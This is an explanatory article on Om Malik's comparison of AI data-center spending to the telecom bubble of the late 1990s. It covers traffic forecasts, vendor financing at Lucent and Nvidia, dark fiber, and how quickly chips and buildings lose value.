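# Om Malik's comparison of the AI infrastructure boom to the telecom bubble

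## Om Malik, Broadbandits and the telecom crash

Om Malik (1966–2026) was a San Francisco technology writer who covered the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s and described its collapse in the book *Broadbandits* (2003). He later used that history to understand investment in artificial intelligence. During the telecom boom, carriers, the companies that own and run telecommunications networks, rushed to lay optical cable for an internet that almost everyone expected to grow far faster than it did. Many borrowed heavily to build and went bankrupt when they did not earn the revenue they expected.

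The AI boom is also a construction boom. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are building data centers and filling them with specialized chips to train AI models and run them for customers. Their capital spending, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings and chips, runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People who remember the telecom crash may wonder whether customers will pay enough to cover it.

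### From chips to networks to venture capital

Malik grew up in Delhi, where his family had no telephone at home for years. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Om Malik About Tech’s History and Future*, from January 2024, he recalled walking half a mile to make a call and the religious ceremony his family held when they finally got a line. He traced his interest in networks to this experience. His first technology reporting job was at Quick Nikkei News, part of the Japanese publisher Nikkei, where he covered microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and machines. He moved on to memory chips, processors and whole computer systems, and then to network equipment makers such as Cisco and 3Com.

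He thought this was the right order to learn the industry in. "The chips always tell you," he told Stratechery, meaning that a reporter who knows what kinds of chips companies are buying can roughly predict the next two years. His example was Google's spending on its own AI chips, which was visible several years before the public excitement about AI. At Forbes, where he joined the team that launched the magazine's website in 1997, he also learned to look for indirect effects. If oil prices rose, the obvious story was that car sales would fall, but the Forbes story was that McDonald's would sell less because fewer people would be on the freeway.

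In July 2000 Malik moved to Red Herring, then one of Silicon Valley's leading magazines, and wrote about telecom there as the market turned. In late 2001 he started GigaOm, at first a one-man technology blog. According to Boing Boing's *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026), he began it partly to promote the book, which was still more than a year from publication. Clay Risen wrote in his New York Times obituary of Malik, excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik, Whose Blog Shaped How Silicon Valley Saw Itself* (2026), that the bust had killed off many of the publications that covered technology, and GigaOm was among the blogs that filled the gap.

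The venture capital firm True Ventures funded GigaOm's growth into a media and research company, which shut down in 2015. Malik was the first founder the firm backed, according to its *Remembering Our Friend Om Malik* (2026). He became a venture partner at True in 2008, a full partner in 2014 and partner emeritus in 2020. True Ventures describes his field as networking and infrastructure. Malik's list of his deals included Ditto, a distributed infrastructure company, and IntentionNet, a networking company that Amazon later bought. He continued writing on his site, om.co, and died on June 24, 2026, according to his family's announcement there, *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026).

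Venture capitalists make money when new infrastructure finds users, and part of Malik's role at True was to push the partners toward bolder bets. Sixteen years of that probably affected his outlook. By his own account, though, his optimism came earlier, from the boom itself. While at Forbes.com, he mocked the investor John Doerr for calling the internet the greatest opportunity to create wealth in history. He told Stratechery that it was the worst thing he had ever written and that he still apologized whenever they met. He was speaking in 2024, so it's hard to know how much of this is hindsight. Either way, Malik wrote a book on the telecom scandals but did not conclude from them that building networks had been foolish, so his comparison of AI to telecom is not simply a prediction of a crash.

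### The book and its critics

The full title is *Broadbandits: Inside the $750 Billion Telecom Heist*. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, calls it the story of "a handful of men and a few dozen companies". The book begins, under the heading "The Fiber Barons", with the men who built the big fiber networks, Bernie Ebbers of WorldCom, Gary Winnick of Global Crossing and Joe Nacchio of Qwest. Later chapters cover the failed broadband service Excite@Home, the equipment makers Nortel and Sycamore, the stock analyst Jack Grubman, who promoted telecom shares, and George Gilder, a pundit who won a following with his predictions about bandwidth. Malik played down the book, telling Stratechery that he had "just created a little handbook of all the scandals".

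Reviewers liked the energy of *Broadbandits*. The Mercury News thought that it would help people who had never read a stock market report understand what had happened. Rob Walker was more critical in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2003* (2003). He called the book "spunky, noisy, and self-righteous" and classed it as an example of what he named Villain Theory, the idea that a few very bad people willfully perverted the system. Walker pointed out that Malik's own evidence often contradicted this theory. Malik calls Enron, the energy company that also traded bandwidth, "clueless" and then accuses it of running a scam, which would be difficult for a clueless company to do. He also quotes, with apparent approval, an executive who sold a company to Qwest because he could see that the bandwidth market would crumble, which makes it unclear who the bandit was in that deal.

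Walker's complaint matters for AI because if theft caused the telecom crash, an AI industry with honest books has little to learn from it. But the economic evidence suggests that the cause was a bad forecast and heavy borrowing, which honest books don't protect against, although there was plenty of theft. In *Fundamental instability* (2006), a study of the crash, the Columbia University economist Eli Noam observes that other countries had the same investor frenzy without fraudulent accounts to set it off.

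### The forecast that traffic doubled every three months

For most of the twentieth century, telephone companies were dull investments. Before its breakup in 1984, AT&T accounted for 83.2 percent of American network activity and equipment manufacturing, and investors treated its shares like bonds. The number of telephone lines in the United States rose every year for over a century, except for three years in the Great Depression. Noam argues that this stability left the industry unprepared for volatility.

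The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American market to new competitors just as fiber optics was changing the cost of moving data. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that both can be understood only in light of those changes in regulation and technology, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and, as it turned out, highly inaccurate.

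The most damaging of these forecasts was that internet traffic doubles every three months or so. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, showed in *Internet growth* at the end of the boom that traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, then settled back to doubling roughly once a year. His case against the popular figure was simple arithmetic. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, so over the six years from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 it would grow by a factor of 16⁶, or almost 17 million. The internet's American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 it would have carried some 240 million terabytes a month. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users at the time had modems that could manage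 at most 28,000 bits per second, and were online for less than an hour a day. The real total for December 2000 was probably between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes.

The badly wrong estimate of how fast internet traffic was doubling survived partly because respectable people and institutions repeated it. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, found it in a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998, which gave the doubling time as 100 days and credited the figure to UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. Odlyzko pointed out in the same discussion that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, UUNet's executives were talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network, not traffic on the internet as a whole. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In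 late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, was still citing the rapid doubling to financial analysts as proof that the supply of American fiber could not keep up with demand.

Many of the people who knew better also kept quiet. The engineers who answered Odlyzko's questions on the mailing list had worked at large networks in the 1990s, and by the end of the decade they were sure the claim was false. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the story useful because expansion plans get little scrutiny when people believe the internet is growing so fast. Odlyzko described a meeting at the end of 2000 with the managers of AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He persuaded them that it was only doubling, and was surprised that many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic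 was growing about fourfold, so the correct figure meant that the company was gaining market share. But the belief that it was losing share had helped the managers get money from headquarters.

### Building, borrowing and falling prices

The carriers built their networks to match the forecast. Capital spending on long-distance networks grew by 29 percent a year from 1996 to 2001, according to figures that Noam collected. Companies installed 105 million miles of optical fiber in the United States from 1980 through 2001, more than 80 million of them after 1995, strategy+business reported. Wall Street encouraged this by valuing carriers on physical measures such as miles of fiber, so a company could raise its share price by laying more of it. Higher share prices also made a carrier look like a safer borrower, and the loans paid for more network. The process reversed once shares began to fall.

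Capacity soon outran use, even where use was growing quickly. Odlyzko had good records for one link, the transatlantic connection of the Swiss academic network. Between May 1996 and February 2001, its traffic grew by 88 percent a year and its capacity by 165 percent a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew about twentyfold and capacity about a hundredfold. The network's users were happy with this because a lightly loaded link is fast, but it's much worse for a company that has to sell the capacity. Some carriers ended up with over 90 percent of their fiber dark, meaning it was laid but carried no traffic.

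Running a network costs almost nothing extra once the cable is in the ground, so carriers with empty fiber cut their prices to win business. According to Noam, circuit prices fell by 50 to 70 percent a year between 1998 and 2003, while traffic doubled annually. A carrier that sold twice as much at half the price took in the same revenue as the year before. At a 70 percent price cut, it took in 40 percent less, while its debts stayed the same. The crash could therefore happen without any fall in demand. The number of internet subscribers rose by about 20 million in 2001, in the middle of the crash.

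Global Crossing, one of the first large telecom companies to fail, filed for bankruptcy protection in early 2002. Its 85,000-mile fiber network was largely unused, and Winnick had by then sold $735 million of stock. Federal investigators looked into whether the company had inflated its revenue. Gerald Faulhaber, a professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that accounting sinks a company only when it covers up bad business. He thought the bad business came first, when everyone overestimated demand and people laid fiber because they believed the forecast.

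WorldCom, the largest of the failures, followed in July 2002. By the following year, estimates of its overstated earnings had reached $9 billion. *WorldCom or WorldCon*, an extract adapted from Malik's book, describes the company from the inside. New competitors had pushed down the price of bandwidth, costs were out of control, and a senior executive remembered that "everything was being done on credit, not cash". To save money, WorldCom told its sales and marketing staff in 1999 to stop buying market research and use stock analysts' reports instead. Those analysts had probably taken much of their own view of the market from companies like WorldCom, whose subsidiary was the source of the 100-day figure.

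### Counting the losses

Estimates of the crash's losses vary widely, mostly because they count different things. According to Noam, the American telecom industry shed more than 180,000 jobs and lost over $1 trillion in stock market value in 2001 and 2002. Worldwide, the industry had run up over $1 trillion in debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion. Network companies cut capital investment by half, so equipment makers slumped too. These figures should not be added together, because a company's share price already reflects its debt.

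According to *Broadbandits*, more than 100 telecom companies went bankrupt, as many others closed, and up to 600,000 telecom workers lost their jobs. The job-loss figure is more than three times Noam's. It may cover more kinds of worker or more countries, but Noam's figure is safer to use for American jobs. The $750 billion in Malik's title is better read as a sign of scale than as a measurement to compare with AI spending.

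The telecom crash overlapped with the better-known dot-com crash but was a separate event. The dot-com bubble was mainly in the shares of internet companies, such as online grocers and pet food sellers, and shareholders took most of the loss when these companies failed. The telecom bubble was mainly in debt that carriers spent on networks. In July 2002 The Economist put the telecom crash at ten times the size of the dot-com crash. Walker objected that Malik made too much of the separation, and he had a point, because the same traffic forecast was used to justify both bubbles. Odlyzko noted that if the internet really grew 16-fold a year, no price was too high for the first company into any online business.

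Debt is the most important part of the telecom crash for the comparison with AI. A dot-com that ran out of investors could close its website and disappear, but a carrier owed interest on the debt that financed its cable, which would sit in the ground for decades whoever ended up owning it. Some of the carriers' credit came from the companies that sold them equipment, a practice that Malik said Lucent Technologies had pioneered.

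## Vendor financing, from Lucent to Nvidia

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to its customers or otherwise funds them, and they use the money to buy its products. Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, did this on a large scale for telecom carriers. Malik brought up Lucent in his January 2024 interview with Stratechery, saying that "nothing is new" and that Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were doing the same thing.

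Malik didn't name any deals. People who compare Nvidia to Lucent now are usually thinking of its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but Nvidia announced that in September 2025, 20 months after the interview. Malik probably meant smaller deals. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and again in 2023, and OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2023 Nvidia had bought shares in several young companies that used its chips, including the AI developer Inflection and CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. These deals were investments, while Lucent mostly made loans, so Malik was stretching the term "vendor financing". A better name for the newer deals is circular financing, which covers any deal in which money invested in a company returns to the investor as sales, directly or through third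 parties.

Malik also overstated Lucent's role when he called it the pioneer of vendor financing. General Motors set up a finance company in 1919 to lend to its dealers and their customers, and Fortune (2025) noted that vendor financing exists to some degree in many industries. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz counts $8.1 billion of financing commitments at Lucent, but Nortel and Cisco were also funding their customers during the telecom boom.

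Lucent had committed to lend customers $8.1 billion, about a fifth of its peak revenue of $37.9 billion in 1999. Customers might not have borrowed the full amount and might have repaid some of what they borrowed, so Lucent's losses on the loans were probably well below $8.1 billion. It lost more when its customers stopped buying. By 2002 its revenue had fallen 69 percent, to $11.8 billion, although part of that drop came from divisions it had spun off. Winstar, a carrier that borrowed from Lucent to buy Lucent's equipment, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

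### A worked example

Vendor financing can lead a supplier to report profits it never collects. Suppose a supplier makes equipment for 60, sells it for 100 and lends the buyer the full price. It books a profit of 40, but it has spent 60 making the equipment and received no cash. If the buyer defaults and the equipment is worthless, the supplier has lost 60. It also has to cancel the 40 of profit it already reported to investors.

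If a supplier sells equipment on credit for 100 and it costs 30 to make, the supplier books a profit of 70. If the buyer defaults without paying anything, the supplier loses the 30 it spent and has to reverse the profit. At a given price, a higher margin therefore reduces the cash loss but increases the profit that has to be reversed.

Now suppose the supplier buys 100 of new shares in the buyer instead of lending, and the buyer spends the 100 on equipment. The supplier is out the same 60 in cash. The buyer owes no interest, so the deal itself can't push it into bankruptcy. But if the buyer fails anyway, shareholders are repaid last, so the supplier would probably recover less than a lender would. In return, the supplier gains if the buyer does well.

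A supplier can also guarantee a bank's loan to a buyer. The bank lends the buyer 100, the buyer pays the supplier in cash, and the supplier looks 40 better off. If the buyer defaults, the supplier pays the bank 100 and ends up down 60, the same loss as if it had made the loan itself.

| Support for a sale at 100 | Production cost | Profit booked | Supplier's cash after the sale | Supplier's cash if the buyer fails |
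|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 60 | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| Loan | 30 | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| Purchase of shares | 60 | 40 | −60 | −60 |
| Guarantee of a bank loan | 60 | 40 | +40 | −60 |

### Nvidia and OpenAI

Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centers drawing at least 10 gigawatts of power in total. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*, most of the money would go toward Nvidia's own hardware.

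The plan fell apart within months. The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had never got past the early stages, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been telling associates the agreement wasn't binding. In an essay on om.co that February, Malik (2026) wrote that "the deal was never real", and that anyone who read the original press release could have known this. The release described a letter of intent under which Nvidia *may* invest up to $100 billion, with the first data centers not expected until the second half of 2026. Huang said Nvidia would still make a very large investment in OpenAI, but when reporters asked whether it would be over $100 billion, he answered, "No, no, nothing like that."

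Malik called this the "announcement economy", in which a company announces an enormous figure, its share price moves, and it hardly matters whether the deal closes. Nvidia's shares had risen 4 percent on the original news. He thought Stargate worked in much the same way. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had launched the $500 billion AI infrastructure project alongside the US president, but Malik described the capital actually committed as "far murkier".

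Malik's essay objects to companies taking credit for deals that might never happen. It doesn't mention Lucent, whose problem was that it shipped real equipment to customers who couldn't pay for it. But his point about Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI applies to Lucent too. OpenAI was rumored to be among Nvidia's largest customers, so Nvidia's sales would suffer if OpenAI fell behind. Malik described this as having "a tiger by the tail". A supplier in that position has a reason to keep funding its customer even when it doubts how the customer is run, as Huang did by the Journal's account.

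Nvidia ended up buying a smaller stake. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Nvidia's share was $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The Information cautioned that the $122 billion was a total of commitments and that OpenAI would not receive much of the cash for a while.

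Nvidia then turned to guarantees. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company might guarantee $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI campus in Ohio and help finance another $350 billion of chips. In August, Nvidia settled on a guarantee of under $120 billion, less than half the $250 billion first reported, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported that the guarantee backed a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia also put $1.5 billion into SB Energy as part of the deal.

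Nvidia's final guarantee for the Ohio campus was up to $105 billion. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia's guarantees across all its partners could reach $118 billion and that it had paid nothing on them by that date. A company memo from November 2025, quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, listed a single guarantee worth at most $860 million, so the maximum had risen about 137-fold in a year.

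### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft, which sells computing time rather than chips, similarly funded its own customer. It promised OpenAI about $13 billion in stages from 2019 onward. OpenAI paid Microsoft to use Azure and gave it a share of revenue.

According to Financial Times figures reproduced in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025), OpenAI appears to have spent more than $12.4 billion over seven quarters at Microsoft's Azure on inference (running trained models to answer requests) alone, nearly as much as Microsoft had promised it in total. OpenAI's implied revenue over the same period was at least $6.8 billion. If the true figure was close to that minimum, customers' payments covered little more than half of the inference bill, and investors, including Microsoft, had to cover the rest.

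Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft ended up holding about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which made OpenAI freer to buy from other providers.

### How close the likeness is

Nvidia rejects the comparison with Lucent. In a leaked memo reported by TechSpot, it wrote that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". The best evidence for its side is its profit. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent, so a product that it sells for 100 costs about 25 to make, close to the supplier in the worked example whose costs were 30. It also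 returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, which a company straining to fund its customers would struggle to do. If every guarantee came due in full, Nvidia would owe less than two quarters' profit. Fortune also treats Nvidia's profits as real, unlike those of some telecom stars, but notes that they depend on a few huge customers.

Relative to sales, however, Nvidia's exposure is no smaller than Lucent's was. At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia sells about $463 billion a year, so its guarantees could reach about a quarter of annual revenue, compared with about a fifth for Lucent's commitments. Nvidia is safer mainly because its profit margin is much higher.

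Nvidia's high margin also protects it less on the Ohio guarantee than it would on a loan for chips. A supplier that lends a customer the price of its own product can lose only what the product cost to make. A construction loan also pays builders and power companies, and Nvidia earns no markup on their work. If Nvidia had to pay $10 billion on that part of the debt, it would lose the full amount, minus whatever it could recover from the site.

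When Malik first made the comparison, Nvidia was buying shares rather than lending, which was a good reason to doubt it. That reason is weaker now that Nvidia has agreed to back debt for OpenAI's Ohio campus and OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. This arrangement is much closer to what Lucent did.

A supplier that holds shares in a customer can also mark them up whenever the customer raises money at a higher price, and count the increase as income. It can't do this with a loan, which is never worth more than the borrower owes. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of non-operating income, according to an analysis quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), which says paper gains inflated the earnings of the whole S&P 500 by about 12 percent. If OpenAI had to sell new shares at a lower price, its investors would have to reverse some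 of those gains, possibly just as OpenAI was cutting its orders.

None of this matters much if enough customers outside the loop are paying for AI, and in March 2026 Malik thought they were starting to. Malik (2026), in *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)*, pointed to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, whose annualized revenue had passed $19 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic had added $6 billion of that in February, almost all of it from Claude Code, its tool for programmers. A few days later, Malik (2026), in *What To Read This Weekend*, took seriously Huang's claim that Nvidia's revenue could quadruple to over a trillion dollars, because he thought AI was moving from a "capex" phase, in which companies spend on building it, to an "opex" phase, in which customers pay for inference as a running cost.

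Malik worried about who would fund the industry in the meantime. In the first of those March essays, he wrote that the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds had been "backstopping this AI frenzy" but were now busy with a crisis at home. He expected that investors in the New York and London stock markets would have to take over, and that companies would have only a short time to sell them shares.

Anthropic's growth is good evidence that the demand isn't just suppliers' money returning to them as sales, but it isn't conclusive, because the carriers also had real and growing numbers of customers. Nvidia's sales are also hard to interpret. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion went to a mixed group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses,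 whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year, raising their share of data center sales from about 31 percent to 44 percent. Many of these buyers have never received money from Nvidia, but the group includes the neoclouds that it funds, so the customers most likely to need its help are in the fastest-growing part of its business.

Critics respond to the point about Nvidia's strong finances by arguing that it arranged for others to take the risk. Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To NVIDIA (Part 2)* concedes that Nvidia did not lend directly to its customers, as Lucent did with Winstar. Instead, it invested in neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, rented computing power back from them and backed their data center leases. Nvidia's support let them borrow tens of billions of dollars from asset managers, who would take the first losses if the neoclouds failed.

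This seems right about the loans, but Nvidia would still lose the sales, and lost sales probably hurt Lucent the most. By November 2026, the neoclouds Nvidia had helped finance were finding it harder to raise money, according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026). Nvidia, meanwhile, was preparing for much more growth. According to secwatch.observer, its commitments to its own suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times the most it could owe on its guarantees.

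## Overbuilt capacity and what a crash leaves behind

If the companies paying for AI data centers run out of money, someone else will end up with the buildings and chips, probably at a large discount. The carriers' fiber changed hands this way, and Malik thought that made Google's network possible.

### Google and the carriers' fiber

Malik told Stratechery in January 2024 that the telecom boom led to overbuilding. Carriers built more capacity than customers would pay for at prices that covered its cost. The crash left behind dark fiber and cheap routers and switches. Google bought all three and built its own network. Malik thought Google could not otherwise have grown so large.

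Malik had reported part of this as it happened. The host of a WNYC Studios radio interview from around 2005 described how Malik noticed an odd job posting at Google, called his contacts and learned that the company had spent a year buying dark fiber around the country for "pennies on the dollar". Malik predicted that Google would look very smart in five years, because bandwidth would become a major cost for everyone even if its price kept falling.

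Light Reading's *Google's Own Private Internet* (2005) supports Malik's account that Google was buying fiber, although most of its sources were anonymous and Google didn't return calls. A year later, Google's Chris Sacca confirmed the large purchases, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006), and said the company needed the fiber to connect its data centers to one another and to AT&T's network.

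The evidence for cheap equipment is weaker. Light Reading's sources said Google was asking manufacturers to bid on an optical equipment contract worth around $100 million. Google may have bought equipment at bargain prices earlier, but by 2005 it was seeking bids as a large carrier would.

Google would probably have built a network even without the crash, though the crash probably let it start sooner and pay less. As Malik later described his 2005 article, he had argued that a company with enough traffic eventually finds it cheaper to own a network than to pay a middleman. In 2008 Google joined a group building a new cable across the Pacific, a project that didn't depend on leftover fiber.

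Malik's argument also relies on the premise that demand grows with capacity. He told Stratechery that every increase in bandwidth brought a new class of applications, much as faster Intel processors had for Windows. He first noticed this in the 1990s, when he used the internet more as his home connection got faster. By his account, Google took off when people had connections of 5 to 15 megabits per second, and Facebook when they had 10 to 50.

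Those are speeds for home connections, though, and much of the carriers' dark fiber ran between cities. A household on dial-up gained little from an unused cable between Chicago and Denver until a phone or cable company improved the line to the house. Google is also a weak example, because search works well enough on a slow connection. Online video is a better one, and Malik elsewhere called Netflix the first real killer app of broadband.

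### How AI loads the network

Malik returned to the subject on May 4, 2026, with two posts. The short one, *How AI Is Changing the Network(s)*, introduces a 5,000-word essay, *Say Hello to the Internet of AI*. He first asked whether AI would change the speeds people need at home, and assumed that AI agents and household devices would fill consumer connections. He concluded that this was still mostly wishful thinking and the heavy traffic was inside and between data centers.

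Training a large model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Each handles part of the calculation, and they constantly exchange results to stay synchronized. This produces long bursts of traffic between particular chips, and almost all of that traffic stays inside the building. Most data centers use a tree-shaped network designed for more predictable traffic. For AI, operators must either overbuild that network at great expense or accept bottlenecks, so Google, Meta and Amazon have designed alternatives.

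Inference looks more like ordinary web traffic. Many users each send a small request and get back a slightly larger response. With AI agents, though, one request can set off a chain of calls to other models and databases. Malik expected inference to drive most of the construction in the long run, since it has to earn back the money spent on training many times over.

AI creates large demand for bandwidth on the fiber links between data centers. Malik cited figures from Zayo, which sells fiber routes, showing that bandwidth purchases for connecting data centers grew 330 percent from 2020 to 2024. In Memphis, demand for these connections rose from 0.3 terabits to 13.2 terabits in one year. Hyperscalers found cheap land and power there, though the city isn't a center of online media.

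### Fiber is scarce again

The essay attributes Meta's multi-year supply agreement with the glassmaker Corning to "a growing shortage of physical fiber." Amazon also has a deal with Corning. IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon and Corning in Multi-Billion-Dollar Fiber Infrastructure Deal in North Carolina* warns that such contracts could leave less fiber for telecom companies, which had far too much of it in 2001.

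Google still buys dark fiber, but no longer from desperate sellers. In July 2026 Verizon disclosed that Google would pay it "well in excess of a billion dollars" to use its dark fiber, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers*. Google already had more than two million miles of fiber in use, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*. Verizon will supply existing cable where it can and build new routes elsewhere.

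This supports Malik's 2024 argument, because it suggests that people eventually found uses for much of what the carriers built. It's weaker evidence that the AI boom is sound. A fiber shortage means companies are ordering faster than factories can produce, but the buyers might be wrong about how much they need. James Crowe of Level 3 also warned of a fiber shortage in late 2000, months before the glut became obvious.

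Malik doesn't draw either conclusion. Neither post mentions the glut of 2001, and the long essay compares AI to nineteenth-century railroads instead. It argues that owning the rails brings power because the owner can charge everyone who uses them, and Malik expected the hyperscalers to do the same with their fiber and subsea cables. He doesn't mention that the railroads also went through overbuilding and mass bankruptcies.

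He also treated some forecasts less carefully than others, calling Cisco's traffic numbers "vendor-flavored" but repeating without comment Zayo's estimate that AI will need 190 million new miles of fiber by 2030. That is more than twice what American companies installed from 1996 through 2001, and Zayo makes money if people believe the estimate. Nokia, which like Cisco sells network equipment, forecasts that AI traffic on long-distance networks will grow 23 percent a year through 2034. At that rate, it would double about every three years and four months, much more slowly than total internet traffic grew in the late 1990s.

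Malik did worry about unneeded capacity in one part of the industry, the phone companies, which want to put AI chips in thousands of small sites near their customers. Nvidia estimates that such sites could eventually hold over 100 gigawatts of AI equipment. Malik had heard similar promises about "edge computing" a decade earlier, and most were not fulfilled. He thought it would usually be cheaper to pool the chips in a hyperscaler's data center, except perhaps for robots and vehicles that need faster responses than a distant data center can provide.

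### How much capacity sits unused

Alderson writes in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that only 2.7 percent of the new fiber was in use by 2002. Tunguz puts use far lower, at under 0.002 percent of available capacity. They could both be right if Alderson is counting the fibers that carried any traffic and Tunguz is counting what all the fiber could have carried with the best equipment. Tunguz also says that speeds could have risen 60,000-fold, which is equivalent to the capacity figure, since one part in 60,000 is about 0.0017 percent.

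The potential was so large because a fiber's capacity depends mostly on the equipment at its ends. Suppose a carrier sends one beam of light down a fiber, and the beam carries 10 gigabits per second. If the carrier installs equipment that sends 80 beams at once, each a slightly different color, the same fiber carries 800 gigabits per second. If later equipment gets 100 gigabits per second out of each beam, the fiber carries 8,000, which is 800 times what it started with, and the carrier hasn't had to lay any new cable. Google's Grace Hopper cable, which opened in 2022, carries 350 terabits per second over 16 pairs of fibers, or about 22,000 gigabits per second per pair.

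The carriers were adding cable while equipment makers were rapidly increasing what each strand could carry. The added capacity per strand made the glut worse, but it also kept the old fiber useful. A buyer could put new equipment on a ten-year-old cable and get a much faster network. Nobody can do this with a ten-year-old chip, although better software can get somewhat more work out of it.

No equally good figure exists for how much AI capacity is idle. Malik's essay has plenty of data on orders and construction but doesn't give the share of new fiber or chips in use. The available evidence suggests a shortage of power rather than of customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough electricity. Malik called power the limiting factor for the whole industry. Where's Your Ed At's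 *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, from March 2026, cites the same physical limits as a reason to doubt that companies can build what they have announced.

An idle chip in a warehouse therefore differs somewhat from dark fiber, which had no customer, but it may be worse to own. TechCentral.ie points out that unused cable can sit until demand catches up, while data centers are expensive to run and their hardware loses value quickly.

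### What would be left after five years

Depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over its expected useful life, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a company spends 100 on an AI data center, 60 on chips that last five years and 40 on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If each loses value evenly, after five years the chips are worth nothing and the rest is worth 30. If a carrier spent 100 on fiber that lasts twenty-five years, the fiber would still be worth 80 after five.

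| What the 100 bought | Left after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips lasting 5 years (60), buildings and power lasting 20 (40) | 72 | 30 | 20 |
| Chips lasting 6 years (60), buildings and power lasting 15 (40) | 75 | 37 | 13 |
| Chips lasting 8 years (60), buildings and power lasting 20 (40) | 81 | 53 | 20 |
| Fiber lasting 25 years (100) | 92 | 80 | 60 |

These are book values, not sale prices. Carriers' fiber sold for a small fraction of its book value because there were so many sellers. The table does show how long an asset can go unsold and still be useful. Google was buying fiber around 2005, roughly five years after the peak of the boom. A company that waited that long after an AI crash would find most of the chips near the end of their lives, whereas one that bought within two years would get a lot of working equipment.

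The split of 60 and 40 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on how long the chips last. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls one forecast's assumed lifespans, up to six years for GPUs and 15 for the buildings, very generous. Nvidia plans to release a new generation every year, so a six-year-old chip would have to earn enough to pay for its power, cooling and space while competing with much newer ones. The buildings may not last as planned either, according to the blog, because those going up now probably can't hold Nvidia's next major generation of racks.

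AI chips may stay useful for longer because those too slow to train the best models can still run smaller ones. Amin Vahdat, a Google executive, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers in its accounts from five years to six in 2024, but went back to five for some of them in 2025, citing the pace of AI development.

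A crash could also extend the life of a chip, because whoever buys it secondhand has less to earn back. Suppose a chip costs 100 new and 10 a year to run, and its owner expects to rent it out for 40 a year. If the rent falls to 20, the owner earns only 10 a year after running costs, or 50 over five years, and loses half the investment. Someone who buys the same chip for 20 after the crash gets the money back in two years. But if the rent falls below 10, the chip isn't worth running even if it's free. Dark fiber rarely has this problem because it costs so little to keep.

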